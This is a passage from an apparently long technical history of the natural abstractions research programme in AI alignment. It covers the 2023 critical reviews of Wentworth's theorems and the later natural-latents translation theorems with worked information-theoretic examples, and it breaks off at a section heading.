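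Jenner wrote most of the review's text and compiled its list of claims. Chan wrote a formal proof of the Telephone theorem, which is about the information that survives a long chain of noisy steps. Lang wrote one for the generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, which is about systems that have a short sufficient summary. Wentworth had published fairly detailed sketches of both proofs about a year and a half earlier. According to the reviewers, nobody had turned either sketch into a full proof before.

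Both sketches held up. Chan's version covers variables that are discrete or have a probability density. It also defines "in the limit" exactly, to mean that the predictions successive players could make about the original message converge in probability. Lang's version also covers networks with undirected links, which Wentworth's argument allowed but his post left out. The arguments about redundant information and minimal latents remained sketches, and the proof of one of them, the locality result, had already failed.

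### Nine claims and their support

The reviewers thought people tended to conflate two claims. The universality claim is that many minds learn similar abstractions. The redundant-information claim is that these abstractions are functions of information recoverable from many separate parts of a system. Either could be true without the other. Minds might converge on concepts that the mathematics of redundancy describes badly, or redundancy might identify a specific body of information that different minds divide up in different ways.

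The reviewers broke each claim into four parts and added a background claim, numbered 0. They did not grade the parts individually, so the last column here combines what they wrote about each.

| | Claim | Support in March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Our universe allows good summaries that are far smaller than the systems they describe | Examples |
| 1a | Most cognitive systems learn parts of the same, relatively small body of information | Examples |
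| 1b | The abstractions they use form a roughly discrete set | Nothing beyond an illustration |
| 1c | General-purpose minds can learn all of these abstractions | Examples, mainly from people |
| 1d | Humans and machine-learning models both use them | Examples, and mixed measurements on neural networks |
| 2a | Natural abstractions are functions of redundant information | Sketches |
| 2b | Resampling or minimal latents give a precise definition of redundant information | Definitions, with sketches of how they relate |
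| 2c | Most information in our universe is not redundant | Examples |
| 2d | Local interactions, noise and chaos are the main reasons for this | A theorem on a related point, otherwise examples |

No theorem implied any part of the universality claim. Wentworth hoped for a "selection theorem", a result of the form "a system under selection pressure X will develop property Y". The pressure could be natural selection or neural network training, and the property would be the use of natural abstractions. Nobody had settled which minds such a theorem should cover, though Wentworth's working answer was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures".

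A commenter on the review argued that the project also needed learning theory. If all minds learn the same abstractions, the project has to work out which abstractions a mind can learn with limited data and computing time. The theorems of 2021 and 2022 are about information present in the world, which a mind may be unable to extract.

The idea of a shared vocabulary depends on claim 1b, which is easy to overlook. Suppose one mind tracks a gear's rotation speed, ω, and its temperature, T, while another tracks only aω + bT, for some constants a and b. Varying a and b gives a continuous range of possible concepts, each keeping slightly different information. Under claim 1b, minds settle on ω and T and ignore nearly all the mixtures.

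Redundancy can't explain why they would. One can read both ω and T, and therefore every mixture of them, off any small patch of the gear, so the mixtures are just as redundant. The 2023 mathematics defined all of a system's redundant information as a single block and included no way to divide it into separate concepts.

The reviewers accepted that intuition and examples gave substantial support to many of the key claims, and warned only against treating the theorems as significant further evidence. One example is that someone who has never seen snow lacks the concept but picks it up from a few sightings. Another is that researchers had found human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself.

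The Telephone theorem bears on part of claim 2d, since it describes the information that survives noisy transmission. Whether noise and chaos destroy most of the rest of the information is a question about physics. The generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem does not directly support any of the nine claims.

### The same information in a different code

The reviewers also object to the use of information theory in all of these results, because mutual information doesn't account for how much computation it takes to infer one variable from the other.

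Their example was a one-way permutation, a function that shuffles a set of values and is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A small illustration is raising 2 to a power and keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11.

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of 2ˣ | 2 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

Every number from 1 to 10 appears exactly once in the bottom row, so the remainder determines x. If x is equally likely to be any of the ten, its entropy is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and the remainder contains all of that information. With a table this small, anyone can look up x from the remainder. With a suitable 600-digit prime in place of 11, the mutual information is still as high as possible, and a computer can still calculate the remainder from x in a few thousand multiplications. But cryptographers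 have long relied on nobody being able to recover x from the remainder.

Suppose one mind stores x and another stores the remainder. The two minds have the same abstraction by the measures used in the theorems, but someone who could read every number in the second mind still couldn't work out x.

This matters because the universality claim is supposed to make alignment easier, which requires people to recognise an AI's version of a concept and translate it with reasonable effort. The reviewers pointed out that interpretability researcher Chris Olah's universality hypothesis covered circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a computation, and not just information. They thought a complete theory of natural abstractions would also have to cover representation. Other researchers had already developed a version of information theory with limits on computation, so the existing results might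 mostly carry over. But the reviewers found it very plausible that the theory would need important changes.

A trained network probably doesn't encrypt its concept of a tree, since it has to use the concept itself. Milder versions of the problem are more likely. For example, in suitable units, a mind that stores ω + T and ω − T has the same information as one that stores ω and T. Translating between them is easy for anyone who knows the rule, but finding the rule is hard in a network with many thousands of units. The objection therefore weakens the hypothesis only slightly, but it greatly weakens the hope of establishing it with information theory alone.

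Wentworth agreed completely, replying that representation had been his main subject for the past month and would probably stay so for a while. But later work has not answered the objection. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one agent's latent is guaranteed to be a function of another's. It measures success by the conditional entropy of one latent given the other, which is zero for x and its remainder, so a one-way permutation passes the test. Wentworth and Lorell describe the result as ensuring translatability "in principle", and leave the agents the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

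At the end of that year, John Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan*, still listed representation among the likely next bottlenecks. By that account, the theory explains a lot about which information a system needs to pass around, but much less about which ways of representing it are natural.

Other researchers have worked on the general problem. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) similarly criticizes Shannon's measure of information for assuming an observer with unlimited computing power. It introduces epiplexity, a measure of the structure that a limited observer can learn from data. Under this approach, the output of a pseudorandom number generator counts as noise, even though a short program produces it. Such a measure could be a useful starting point, but the encoding problem also requires comparing two observers who have learned the same structure in different forms.

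The commenter who asked for learning theory ran into the same obstacle. They sketched a possible theorem in which two agents in the same universe, with access to similar information, come to hold similar beliefs in the long run. Even if someone proved it, the theorem would show only that the agents believe similar things, not that they store those beliefs in a similar form. The commenter thought that agents need some efficient internal language in order to learn, and that a theorem about natural abstractions might have to relate those languages to each other.

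### How formal the work should have been

The reviewers also criticised Wentworth's way of working. They thought intuition and examples were great for introducing an idea, but wanted exact statements to follow. A single counterexample can refute an exact claim, whereas a critic of a claim with many slightly different readings has to refute them all. Exact statements also show where a theorem ends and its interpretation begins, which a quick reader of the posts could easily get wrong. The reviewers cited the failed theorem about redundant information as an example of the errors that formal proofs help to catch.

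They also complained that the posts made few connections to existing work. Machine-learning researchers had spent years studying whether separately trained networks learn the same features, and philosophers had long argued over natural kinds, the categories that correspond to real divisions in the world. If Wentworth had explained which of his ideas were new and which were new perspectives on old ones, specialists could have followed the work more easily, and the project could have used their evidence. The reviewers also worried about the lack of major experiments.

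One response would be to divide the labour, with some people supplying ideas and others proving, testing and explaining them. The reviewers did not object to this, and cited the invention of the transistor as a case where it worked. But somebody has to do the other jobs, and thirteen months after Wentworth had hoped a mathematician would tidy up the resampling proofs, none had done so.

Wentworth defended his approach by arguing that one should add formality only when it is the right formality. He thought the eventual theory would clearly deal with finite systems and approximations, but he didn't yet know the best way to handle them. Treating infinite limits rigorously would have meant careful work on statements the theory was going to replace. So he wrote sketches at the level of precision he expected to carry over to the final version.

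He also argued that academic incentives push people to make their work easy to defend, sometimes by adding formal assumptions that fit reality badly in order to complete a proof. Wentworth wanted to find the right pieces quickly and explain them well enough for others to help, and to leave proofs that could withstand any critic until he had all the pieces.

*Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, the reviewers' appendix, says that a better framework for finite systems might make some of the formal work they proposed obsolete. Wentworth changed the framework within the year. A December 2023 forum post, also called *Natural Latents*, set out a version of the theory that handles approximation, and the later theorems about translation use neither of the results that Chan and Lang had proved.

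But the argument is a better reason not to polish a proof than not to check it. A more careful attempt at a proof might have exposed the problem with the failed theorem about redundant information before Wentworth built other results on it.

In the discussion that followed, the reviewers accepted much of what Wentworth said about academia and attributed the remaining difference to how much precision helps in finding true results quickly. The larger disagreement was about how much work was left. *Natural Abstractions* quotes an estimate that the core theory was "80% nailed down", which the reviewers did not believe. They expected most of the work to be in turning the ideas into substantial statements about finite systems. Wentworth conceded that their instincts might be better than his, given how hard the finite case had been.

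The reviewers and Wentworth also disagreed about whether alignment research needs a theory of abstraction this early. The reviewers compared it to measure theory, which provides the formal foundations of probability, though people can do a lot of useful probability without it. Wentworth replied that the need becomes clear only to people who have repeatedly tried and failed to define agents and values without such a theory. That may be true, but his reply gives outsiders no way to check whether the theory is needed.

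### Soares and the finite number of windows

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posted a separate and blunter review on 28 March 2023. He had independently hoped for a theory of this kind. Even a superintelligence, unless it could simulate every collision, would have to use a gas's energy or something equivalent to predict a particle's velocity far ahead, and Soares hoped that "window" and "tree" were roughly the same sort of concept as energy. He had questioned Wentworth at length, including on a journey of about 36 hours, and came away thinking that Wentworth had good intuitions but oversold his technical results.

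The main example was a theorem about resampling. Let X1, X2, … be infinitely many variables, and let F(X) be everything that survives when one redraws them one at a time. Take any function f(X) with finite entropy, and any infinite sequence of distinct variables Xσ(1), Xσ(2), … from the system. Wentworth claimed that

I(f(X); Xσ(k), Xσ(k+1), … | F(X)) → 0 as k → ∞.

In words, once someone knows F(X), the variables far enough along the sequence reveal almost nothing more about f(X). Soares didn't particularly doubt this, but he objected that the theorem required infinitely many variables. He had found a case where the mutual information in the infinite system differs from the value that larger and larger finite systems approach, so the theorem could not be used even as an approximation.

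Endless resampling preserves the length of the measured stick from the previous section only if there are infinitely many measurements. Soares concluded that the theorem could not explain the concept of a window, because the world has only finitely many windows. The theorem works at infinity but breaks down for finite systems, while physicists often use formulas with the opposite problem.

Wentworth replied that these conversations happened when his estimate of how widely the mathematics applied was at a peak, but he doubted that this fully explained why they saw the work differently. Another forum user had not felt misled, because Wentworth had always described the mathematics in conversation as a search for reasonable definitions. Soares agreed that Wentworth had given such warnings, but thought he had oversold the results anyway.

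Soares also challenged Wentworth on the generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, which assumes that a short summary of the data exists. Wentworth had been treating this as if it followed whenever the unknown parameter was small, but it doesn't. Suppose measurements scatter around an unknown position according to a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but produces extreme values far more often. The position is a single number, yet no smooth summary of fixed length keeps all the information in the measurements about it. In general, one has to keep every value, though not their order. Soares thought the real task was to explain why short summaries are so common, whereas the theorem assumes they exist. Wentworth accepted that this was a "great big gap" to which he had not paid enough attention.

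Soares remained enthusiastic about the research direction but expected a different outcome than Wentworth did. He thought any definition loose enough to include windows would allow a great many natural abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and objectives would determine which ones it uses. That would undercut claim 1a, which requires the shared information to be fairly small.

### Why the discussion faded

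In a later comment on *Natural Abstractions*, Jenner stood by the review's criticisms but doubted that it had been very useful. Jenner also regretted that the three reviewers had not made their overall impression clear enough. They and Wentworth hardly seemed to disagree on specific points, yet Jenner found Wentworth's posts "wildly more optimistic" about the project than seemed justified.

Jenner had wanted to correct some junior researchers' overly optimistic view of the project's progress, and to make it easier for them to contribute. Both aims mattered less once fewer people were interested, and Jenner's impression was that people now discussed natural abstractions much less than in early 2023. Wentworth was writing less about them, and he no longer mentored in MATS, a training programme through which many newcomers enter alignment research. People were also excited about other work,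 such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, keeping untrusted models under control, and building "model organisms", models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study them. Jenner added that many people might have become more pessimistic about natural abstractions without saying so, or that the impression of a decline might be wrong.

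## Natural latents: when one agent's concept can be translated into another's

In December 2023 Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell replaced the infinite limits of the earlier theorems with two conditions, which a variable can meet exactly or to within a stated number of bits. A variable that meets both is a natural latent. The question had also become more specific. If two agents make the same predictions about some part of the world, but each explains it in its own way, when can one agent be sure that its concept is contained in whatever the other uses?

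In general, one agent's concept can't be translated into another's. In their September 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell trace the problem to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who popularised the point that theories can agree on every testable prediction and still have completely different internal structures. A May 2024 post, *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, gives a small example. Alice models a list of numbers as rolls of one biased die. Bob predicts the same numbers equally well with a big neural network in which no part is labelled "bias".

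### Mediation and redundancy

In a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, X1 and X2 are the detailed states of two well-separated chunks. A latent Λ can have two useful properties.

- **Mediation.** X1 and X2 are independent given Λ, so P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) · P(X2 | Λ). Someone who knows the temperature can't learn anything more about one chunk by inspecting the other, because chaotic collisions have scrambled all the other details.
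- **Redundancy.** Each observable alone fixes Λ, so there are functions f1 and f2 with Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2). Either chunk is enough to work out the temperature.

The temperature has both properties, which makes it a natural latent over the two chunks.

Either property is easy to satisfy alone. X1 is always a mediator, since someone who already knows X1 can learn nothing more about it from X2, and a constant is always redundant. Satisfying both is difficult because a mediator has to include everything the observables share, even partially, while a redundant variable can include only what is fully present in both.

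For a real gas, both conditions hold only approximately. The mediation error is the KL divergence between the true distribution and one in which Λ explains everything:

D( P(Λ, X1, X2) ‖ P(Λ) · P(X1 | Λ) · P(X2 | Λ) ).

With two observables, the mediation error equals I(X1; X2 | Λ), the number of bits they still share once Λ is known. The redundancy error is the larger of H(Λ | X1) and H(Λ | X2), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing only one observable.

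In the whispering game from the Telephone theorem, which has a clean bit and a noisy bit, the original message and the one twenty steps later both contain the clean bit, so its redundancy error is zero. Given the clean bit, the two messages share only the 0.0001 bits of information that survive in the noisy bit, and this is the mediation error. The clean bit is therefore a very good natural latent after twenty steps, with no need for an infinite limit. After two steps the mediation error is 0.32 bits, so the clean bit is a much poorer natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell give a general example of this kind, a Markov chain that almost certainly conserves one part of its state over some period and scrambles the rest.

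### A mediator determines anything redundant

The central theorem concerns two different latents. Suppose Λ is a mediator with error at most ε_med, and Λ′ is redundant with error at most ε_red. Then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

If both errors are zero, Λ′ is a function of Λ, because Λ accounts for all the dependence between X1 and X2, and any information found in both must therefore also be in Λ.

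The proof has four steps.

1. Suppose Λ is known. Reading X1 as well would remove some of the remaining uncertainty about Λ′ and leave the rest: H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X1 | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X1).
2. The part it leaves is at most ε_red, because X1 alone nearly fixes Λ′.
3. X2 also nearly fixes Λ′, so X1 can reveal little about Λ′ beyond what it reveals about X2. In symbols, I(Λ′; X1 | Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X2).
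4. The two terms on the right are at most ε_med and ε_red. Adding the ε_red from step 2 gives the bound.

A forum post, *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms*, proves the theorem in much the same way using mutual information. Wentworth and Lorell prefer to prove it with diagrams. They start from X1 ← Λ → X2, attach one copy of Λ′ to X1 and another to X2, and then remove X1 and X2. This leaves Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′, where the two copies of Λ′ are independent given Λ. That is possible only if Λ determines Λ′. Each copy adds at most ε_red to the error, so the total bound is the same.

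The diagram proof appeared in July 2024 in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*. Earlier versions of the theorem allowed latents to contain random noise but required an extra assumption about how the two latents are related. An October 2024 post, *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, and the first version of the paper, dated March 2025, still took this approach. In a note on the rewrite, Wentworth and Lorell called that version of the paper "mediocre" and its main caveat "ugly and confusing".

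The bound is useful only if the errors are small compared with the latent's entropy. In the gear example, if each of the two sensors is right 90% of the time, either reading alone leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the gear's speed. The theorem then guarantees only that an exact mediator leaves at most 0.94 bits of uncertainty, which is a weak bound because the speed is a 1-bit variable. If the sensors are right 99.9% of the time, the bound falls to 0.023 bits.

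### The coin example

The 2025 paper gives a numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, takes the median of the flips (1 if most are heads, 0 if most are tails), and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. X1 and X2 are the two batches of flips, Λ is the bias, and Λ′ is the median of the first batch.

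The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch fixes its own median exactly. The second batch usually has the same median, but not always, and the redundancy error is the uncertainty that it leaves about the first. This depends on how many heads it contains:

| Heads in the second batch | Uncertainty about the first batch's median |
|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 bits |
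| 520 | 0.68 bits |
| 550 | 0.09 bits |
| 600 | under 0.0001 bits |

Under Carol's prior, every number of heads from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely. Wentworth and Lorell's script averages the uncertainty about the median over all 1,001 cases and gets 0.058 bits. They also check this by hand. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in serious doubt only if the bias lies within 0.03 of one half. The probability of that is about 6%, and the uncertainty is then roughly 1 bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

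The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Only one of the two batches contributes any error, so counting them separately removes the factor of 2 and gives 0.058 bits, a step the paper leaves as an exercise. The uncertainty, calculated directly, is about 0.041 bits. The theorem's general bound is almost three times too high, but still small enough to be informative.

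The median is not a natural latent because, although it is nearly redundant, it is a poor mediator. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, since each gives a good estimate of the exact bias, and the median accounts for less than 1 bit of that.

### Smallest, largest and unique

Three corollaries follow when a single latent Λ is both a mediator and redundant.

- **It is the smallest mediator.** Λ is redundant, so every other mediator determines it. Any variable that explains why the two chunks of gas resemble each other must contain the temperature.
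- **It is the largest redundant variable.** Λ is a mediator, so it determines every other redundant variable. Either chunk reveals whether the gas is hotter than 50 °C, and so does the temperature.
- **It is unique up to relabelling.** If two latents are both natural, each determines the other. They can differ only as Celsius differs from Fahrenheit.

In the approximate case, "determines" means that the remaining uncertainty is within the theorem's bound. The first corollary also fixes a problem in part of the 2022 theory. Wentworth had defined a minimal latent as the smallest mediator, but that definition gave no simple way to check whether a variable was minimal. One can check mediation and redundancy without searching through every other possible latent.

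### The translation theorem

Alice and Bob each have a model with its own latent, Λᴬ or Λᴮ. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- They give the same probabilities to every combination of values of X1 and X2.
- Λᴬ mediates between X1 and X2 in Alice's model.
- Λᴮ mediates between X1 and X2 in Bob's model.

Alice doesn't know which latent Λᴮ Bob uses, and wants a guarantee that her latent Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ in every case. By the theorem, she has this guarantee if and only if Λᴬ is a natural latent.

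For the "if" direction, suppose Λᴬ is natural. Then it is redundant. Bob's latent Λᴮ is a mediator by assumption, and a mediator determines anything redundant, so Λᴮ determines Λᴬ.

For the "only if" direction, suppose Λᴬ is a function of every latent that Bob could use. Bob could use X1 as his latent, since X1 is always a mediator, so Λᴬ must be a function of X1. By the same argument, Λᴬ must be a function of X2. These two facts are the redundancy condition. Λᴬ is a mediator by assumption, so it is a natural latent.

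Both directions also hold approximately. If Bob's latent has a mediation error of ε_med and Alice's has a redundancy error of ε_red, the uncertainty about Λᴬ given Λᴮ is at most ε_med + 2ε_red. In the other direction, if every mediator Bob could choose determines Λᴬ to within ε bits, then X1 and X2 each do too, so the redundancy error of Λᴬ is at most ε.

We can ask how Alice's latent depends on Bob's, even though the two belong to different models, because Bob can define Alice's latent in his own model. An exact natural latent is a function of the observables, which both models share, so Bob can apply Alice's function to them. An approximate natural latent leaves some ambiguity in this definition, but Wentworth and Lorell showed in the March 2025 version that the ambiguity is small if the observables nearly determine the latent.

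The proof of the "if" direction uses only the redundancy of Alice's latent. Her concept "hotter than 50 °C" is far from being a mediator, but it is redundant, so Bob's latent determines it too. The paper's claim that only natural latents have guaranteed translations therefore depends on assuming that Alice's latent is a mediator. Without that assumption, even a constant would have a guaranteed translation. A natural latent is better described as the most informative concept that Alice can be sure of translating.

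For the die and the neural network, let X1 be the first 100 numbers and X2 the next 100. If a researcher finds activations in Bob's network that mediate between the two halves, those activations must encode the die's bias, at least approximately, and may encode other things too. If the researcher finds activations that can be estimated from either half alone, the die's bias determines them, but they might represent only part of it, such as how often the die lands on 1 or 2. Activations with both properties are equivalent to the bias.

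Wentworth and Lorell suggest a similar use in science. Suppose an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a later theory introduces new latents that explain how the parts are related. Any natural latent of the old theory is then a function of the new latents. A scientist could check the two conditions before anyone has thought of the later theory.

### When natural latents exist

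The translation theorem applies only where there is a natural latent to translate. An exact one requires two functions with f1(X1) = f2(X2) every time, and X1 and X2 must be independent given that common value. In this table of joint probabilities, they are:

| | X2 = a | X2 = b | X2 = c | X2 = d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = a | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = b | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = c | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
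| X1 = d | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Each observable reveals which block the pair is in, and the two observables are independent within a block. The block is the natural latent, and it contains 1 bit.

Without the zeros, any two values could occur together, as with the gear's two sensors, so f1 and f2 would have to be constant. A constant is a mediator only if X1 and X2 are independent. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* gives a simple example in which X1 is a fair bit and X2 is a copy of it, except that 1% of the time an unrelated random bit replaces the copy. The two still share 0.955 bits, but no exact natural latent exists. X1 is a good approximate one, because it is a perfect mediator and someone who sees only X2 has just 0.045 bits of uncertainty about it.

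Continuous quantities are harder. Wentworth and Lorell's favourite example is one of these, the bias of a die or coin. The bias is an exact mediator between two batches of rolls or flips. But it is a real number, and no finite batch can determine all its digits, so they say that each batch determines it only "to reasonable precision".

*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* calculates how much this matters. It uses a more lenient measure of redundancy error, I(Λ; X2 | X1), which is the information about the latent that the second batch adds to the first. For the die's bias this is about half a bit, and longer batches don't reduce it, because the second batch always doubles the amount of data. Doubling the data halves the variance of the estimate, which adds about half a bit of information.

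Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover from one batch, but the two batches still share information about the digits that the rounding removed, so the mediation error goes up. The post works out the best trade-off for two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ. An exact mediator has a redundancy error of at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits, which approaches half a bit as ρ approaches 1. If neither error has to be zero, the larger of them is at least about 0.2 bits when ρ is close to 1. The 2025 paper's own measure, H(Λ | X1), is never smaller than the lenient one, so these lower bounds apply to it as well.

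An error of 0.2 bits may not matter much if the observables share a lot of information. Two Gaussians with a correlation of 0.9999, for example, share about 6 bits. Even so, measuring more carefully can't make approximate natural latents over noisy measurements of this kind arbitrarily accurate.

### Many observables

Most systems have far more than two parts. If each part alone nearly determines the latent, the bound stays at ε_med + 2ε_red for any number of parts, because the proof needs only two of them. But small parts rarely contain that much information. For example, you can learn very little about a die's bias from a single roll.

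The 2023 theory and the March 2025 paper used a weaker form of redundancy, which requires only that any single observable can be dropped without losing information about the latent. A thousand die rolls meet this condition, since 999 of them give almost the same estimate of the bias as all 1,000. But under this weaker form, the proved error bound grows with the number of observables and is quite poor for a thousand rolls. The September 2025 paper still includes this example and warning, although its main definition of redundancy is the stricter one, which a single roll fails to meet.

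Grouping the observables solves this problem. Wentworth and Lorell split the thousand rolls into two batches of 500 and treat each batch as one observable. Grouping also helps in the gear example. If each of the two patches of metal has fifteen of the 90% sensors instead of one, a majority vote on either patch is wrong about 3 times in 100,000, and the redundancy error drops from 0.47 bits to less than 0.001 bits.

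### When the agents' predictions differ slightly

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probabilities to the observables. Unlike the other conditions, this one does not tolerate small errors. Wentworth and Lorell themselves showed in a 2024 post that nearly equal predictions do not guarantee nearly equivalent latents, using a counterexample made from tiny mixtures of two distributions.

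Suppose a channel transmits a million random bits, with input X1 and output X2. If the channel works, the output equals the input, and if it is broken, the output is unrelated noise. Alice assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the channel being broken, while Bob assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to it working.

For Alice, the message X1 is a natural latent. It mediates exactly, and the output determines it unless the channel is broken, so the redundancy error is about 10⁶ × 2⁻⁵⁰, or a billionth of a bit. For Bob, a constant is a natural latent. It is exactly redundant, and its mediation error is also about a billionth of a bit because the input and output are almost certainly unrelated.

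The KL divergence between Alice's and Bob's predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, but Alice's latent contains a million bits, none of which can be recovered from Bob's constant. This rules out the hoped-for general bound, under which the gap between the latents would be at most a modest multiple of the gap between the predictions.

This is a different problem from the 1% noise above, although *Two Classical Answers* treats the two as essentially the same. With the noise, there is no exact natural latent, but there is still a good approximate one. In the channel example, both agents have excellent approximate natural latents, but the latents don't match.

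The example requires two agents who are confident of opposite things. A single use of the channel would show which one is right, since a million matching bits could hardly be a coincidence. Two agents with plenty of data about the same process are therefore unlikely to disagree in this way. The danger is greater in situations that neither has seen before, where an alignment researcher would especially want a guarantee.

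*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*, from August 2024, offers a partial remedy. It proves that a latent that stays natural when the proportions of a mixture change is also natural over each distribution in the mixture. In the channel example, one such latent equals the message if the output matches the input, and is blank otherwise. Whatever the probability that the channel works, this latent's redundancy error is at most 1 bit and its mediation error is practically zero. Alice and Bob can therefore use the same definition, even though the latent is nearly always the message in Alice's model and nearly always blank in Bob's.

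Another approach uses a different kind of agent. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* describes a customer who orders an unfamiliar drink by pointing at someone else's glass, and a bartender who understands which drink the customer means. Both are Solomonoff inductors, idealised reasoners that consider every computer program that could have produced their data and favour the short ones. Wentworth thinks this version of the theory still holds when the agents agree only approximately. A reader objected that it avoids the problem only because both agents observe the same data.

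### Agreeing on the parts

The agents also have to agree on how to divide the world into X1 and X2. Suppose a movable piston separates two gases. At equilibrium both have the same pressure, but their temperatures and densities may differ. If X1 and X2 are chunks of gas from opposite sides of the piston, the natural latent is the pressure. If both chunks are from the same side, it is the pressure, temperature and density together. An agent that compares chunks across the piston and one that compares chunks within a side will correctly arrive at different concepts.

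Wentworth and Lorell call this assumption crucial, and usually picture the observables as separate in space or time. The mathematics doesn't require that separation, so it can't rule out strange divisions like those that worried the 2023 reviewers. However, the agents only need to agree about two parts. They may have learned from different sources and may disagree about everything else.

### Bob's side of the translation

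It is reasonable to assume that Bob's latent is a mediator if Λᴮ stands for everything in his model that links the two observables. The assumption is less safe if Λᴮ is only a few units that a researcher has examined in a neural network, because those units may account for only part of what X1 and X2 share. Whatever they leave unexplained adds to the error in the translation.

Bob can meet the assumption without having a usable version of Alice's concept. If he memorises X1, his latent is an exact mediator, and the theorem guarantees that one can compute Alice's concept from it. That was already clear, because her concept is redundant. The theorem also puts no limit on how hard the computation is, so the reviewers' objection about encodings still stands.

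The theorem also doesn't show that a trained network will represent a natural latent as a distinct variable. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect this. Having to predict X2 from X1 through a narrow bottleneck favours keeping only the smallest mediator. Having to avoid depending too much on any single input favours tracking what is redundant, and the natural latent is the largest redundant variable. They also point to evidence that separately trained networks develop similar representations. These arguments are reasonable, but they concern what training tends to favour, which the proof doesn't address.

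### Everyday concepts

It is also unclear which everyday concepts are natural latents, and over what observables. You can't tell from a single atom whether it is part of a dog or a cat, so "dog" is not redundant over atoms. The face, the bark and the genome work better as observables, because each identifies the animal fairly well. The general properties of dogs raise a similar problem. You can't reliably learn how many legs dogs usually have from one dog, since it may have three, but two random groups of a thousand dogs would give nearly the same answer.

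"Dog" therefore seems to involve at least two latents. One is whether an animal is a dog, which is natural over the animal's features. The other is what dogs are like in general, which is natural over large groups of dogs. Each depends on the other, because identifying dogs requires knowing what they are like, which we learn from animals we have identified as dogs. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* calls natural latents "a fairly low-level tool" and says most words probably refer to more complicated structures built from several of them. At the time, Wentworth and Lorell were trying to extend the guarantee to a simple model of clusters, with two sets of latents that are each natural given the other.

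## The conjecture that was proved, withdrawn and proved again, 2025 to 2026

The translation theorem covers only latents that each observable nearly determines, so a coin's exact bias doesn't quite qualify. Wentworth and Lorell also had a looser definition, which ignores anything that observation could never determine. In 2025 they set out to prove that whenever a latent of the looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind does too.

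### Two kinds of natural latent

Both kinds have the same mediation error, I(X1; X2 | Λ), and differ only in how they measure redundancy.

- **Stochastic natural latent.** The redundancy errors are I(Λ; X2 | X1) and I(Λ; X1 | X2), the information that each observable adds about the latent when one already has the other.
- **Deterministic natural latent.** This is the kind in the previous section, with redundancy errors H(Λ | X1) and H(Λ | X2).

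A latent is natural to within ε if none of its three errors is larger than ε. The two measures of redundancy are related by

H(Λ | X1) = I(Λ; X2 | X1) + H(Λ | X1, X2).

The last term is the uncertainty that remains after seeing both observables. It can't be negative, so every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one. The reverse is false, because appending the results of 100 unrelated coin tosses to a latent leaves its stochastic errors unchanged but raises H(Λ | X1) and H(Λ | X2) by 100 bits each.

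Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data because their three conditions require each of the variables X1, X2 and Λ to mediate between the other two, and a researcher can search a dataset for such triples. Deterministic latents give a stronger guarantee. In the March 2025 draft of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell used stochastic latents and could prove only that one agent's latent was a *stochastic* function of the other's, meaning a function with some randomness. They also had to assume that the two agents' latents interact only through the environment.

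Deterministic latents remove both the randomness and the extra assumption. But in a comment under the May 2025 post *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, Wentworth and Lorell's side of the discussion acknowledged that Bayesian world models are full of stochastic functions. A theory of deterministic latents would therefore probably be "assuming our way out of reality", unless a deterministic latent exists wherever a stochastic one does.

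### Why it seemed likely

The proof is short if all the errors are zero. If x1 and x2 can occur together, the redundancy conditions require x1 alone, x2 alone and the pair to lead to the same beliefs about Λ. The same applies to any other value that can occur with x1 or x2, then to any value that can occur with those, and so on. The possible pairs therefore fall into separate blocks, as in the table in the previous section, and Λ can carry no information about the observables except which block they are in. The block label is a natural latent, and either observable determines it.

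With small errors, the blocks can blur into each other. Suppose someone picks one of 32 coins, whose chances of landing heads rise in equal steps from 0 to 1, and flips it 200 times for X1 and another 200 times for X2. Neighbouring coins' chances differ by about 0.032, but 200 flips of a roughly fair coin give its bias only to within about 0.035, so it is often impossible to tell the coin from its neighbours.

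If each coin has a five-bit label, an obvious idea is to keep only the leading bits. As with rounding a bias, each further bit improves mediation and worsens redundancy, so a proof using this idea would have to show that there is always a number of bits for which both are acceptable.

### The bounties and the first proof

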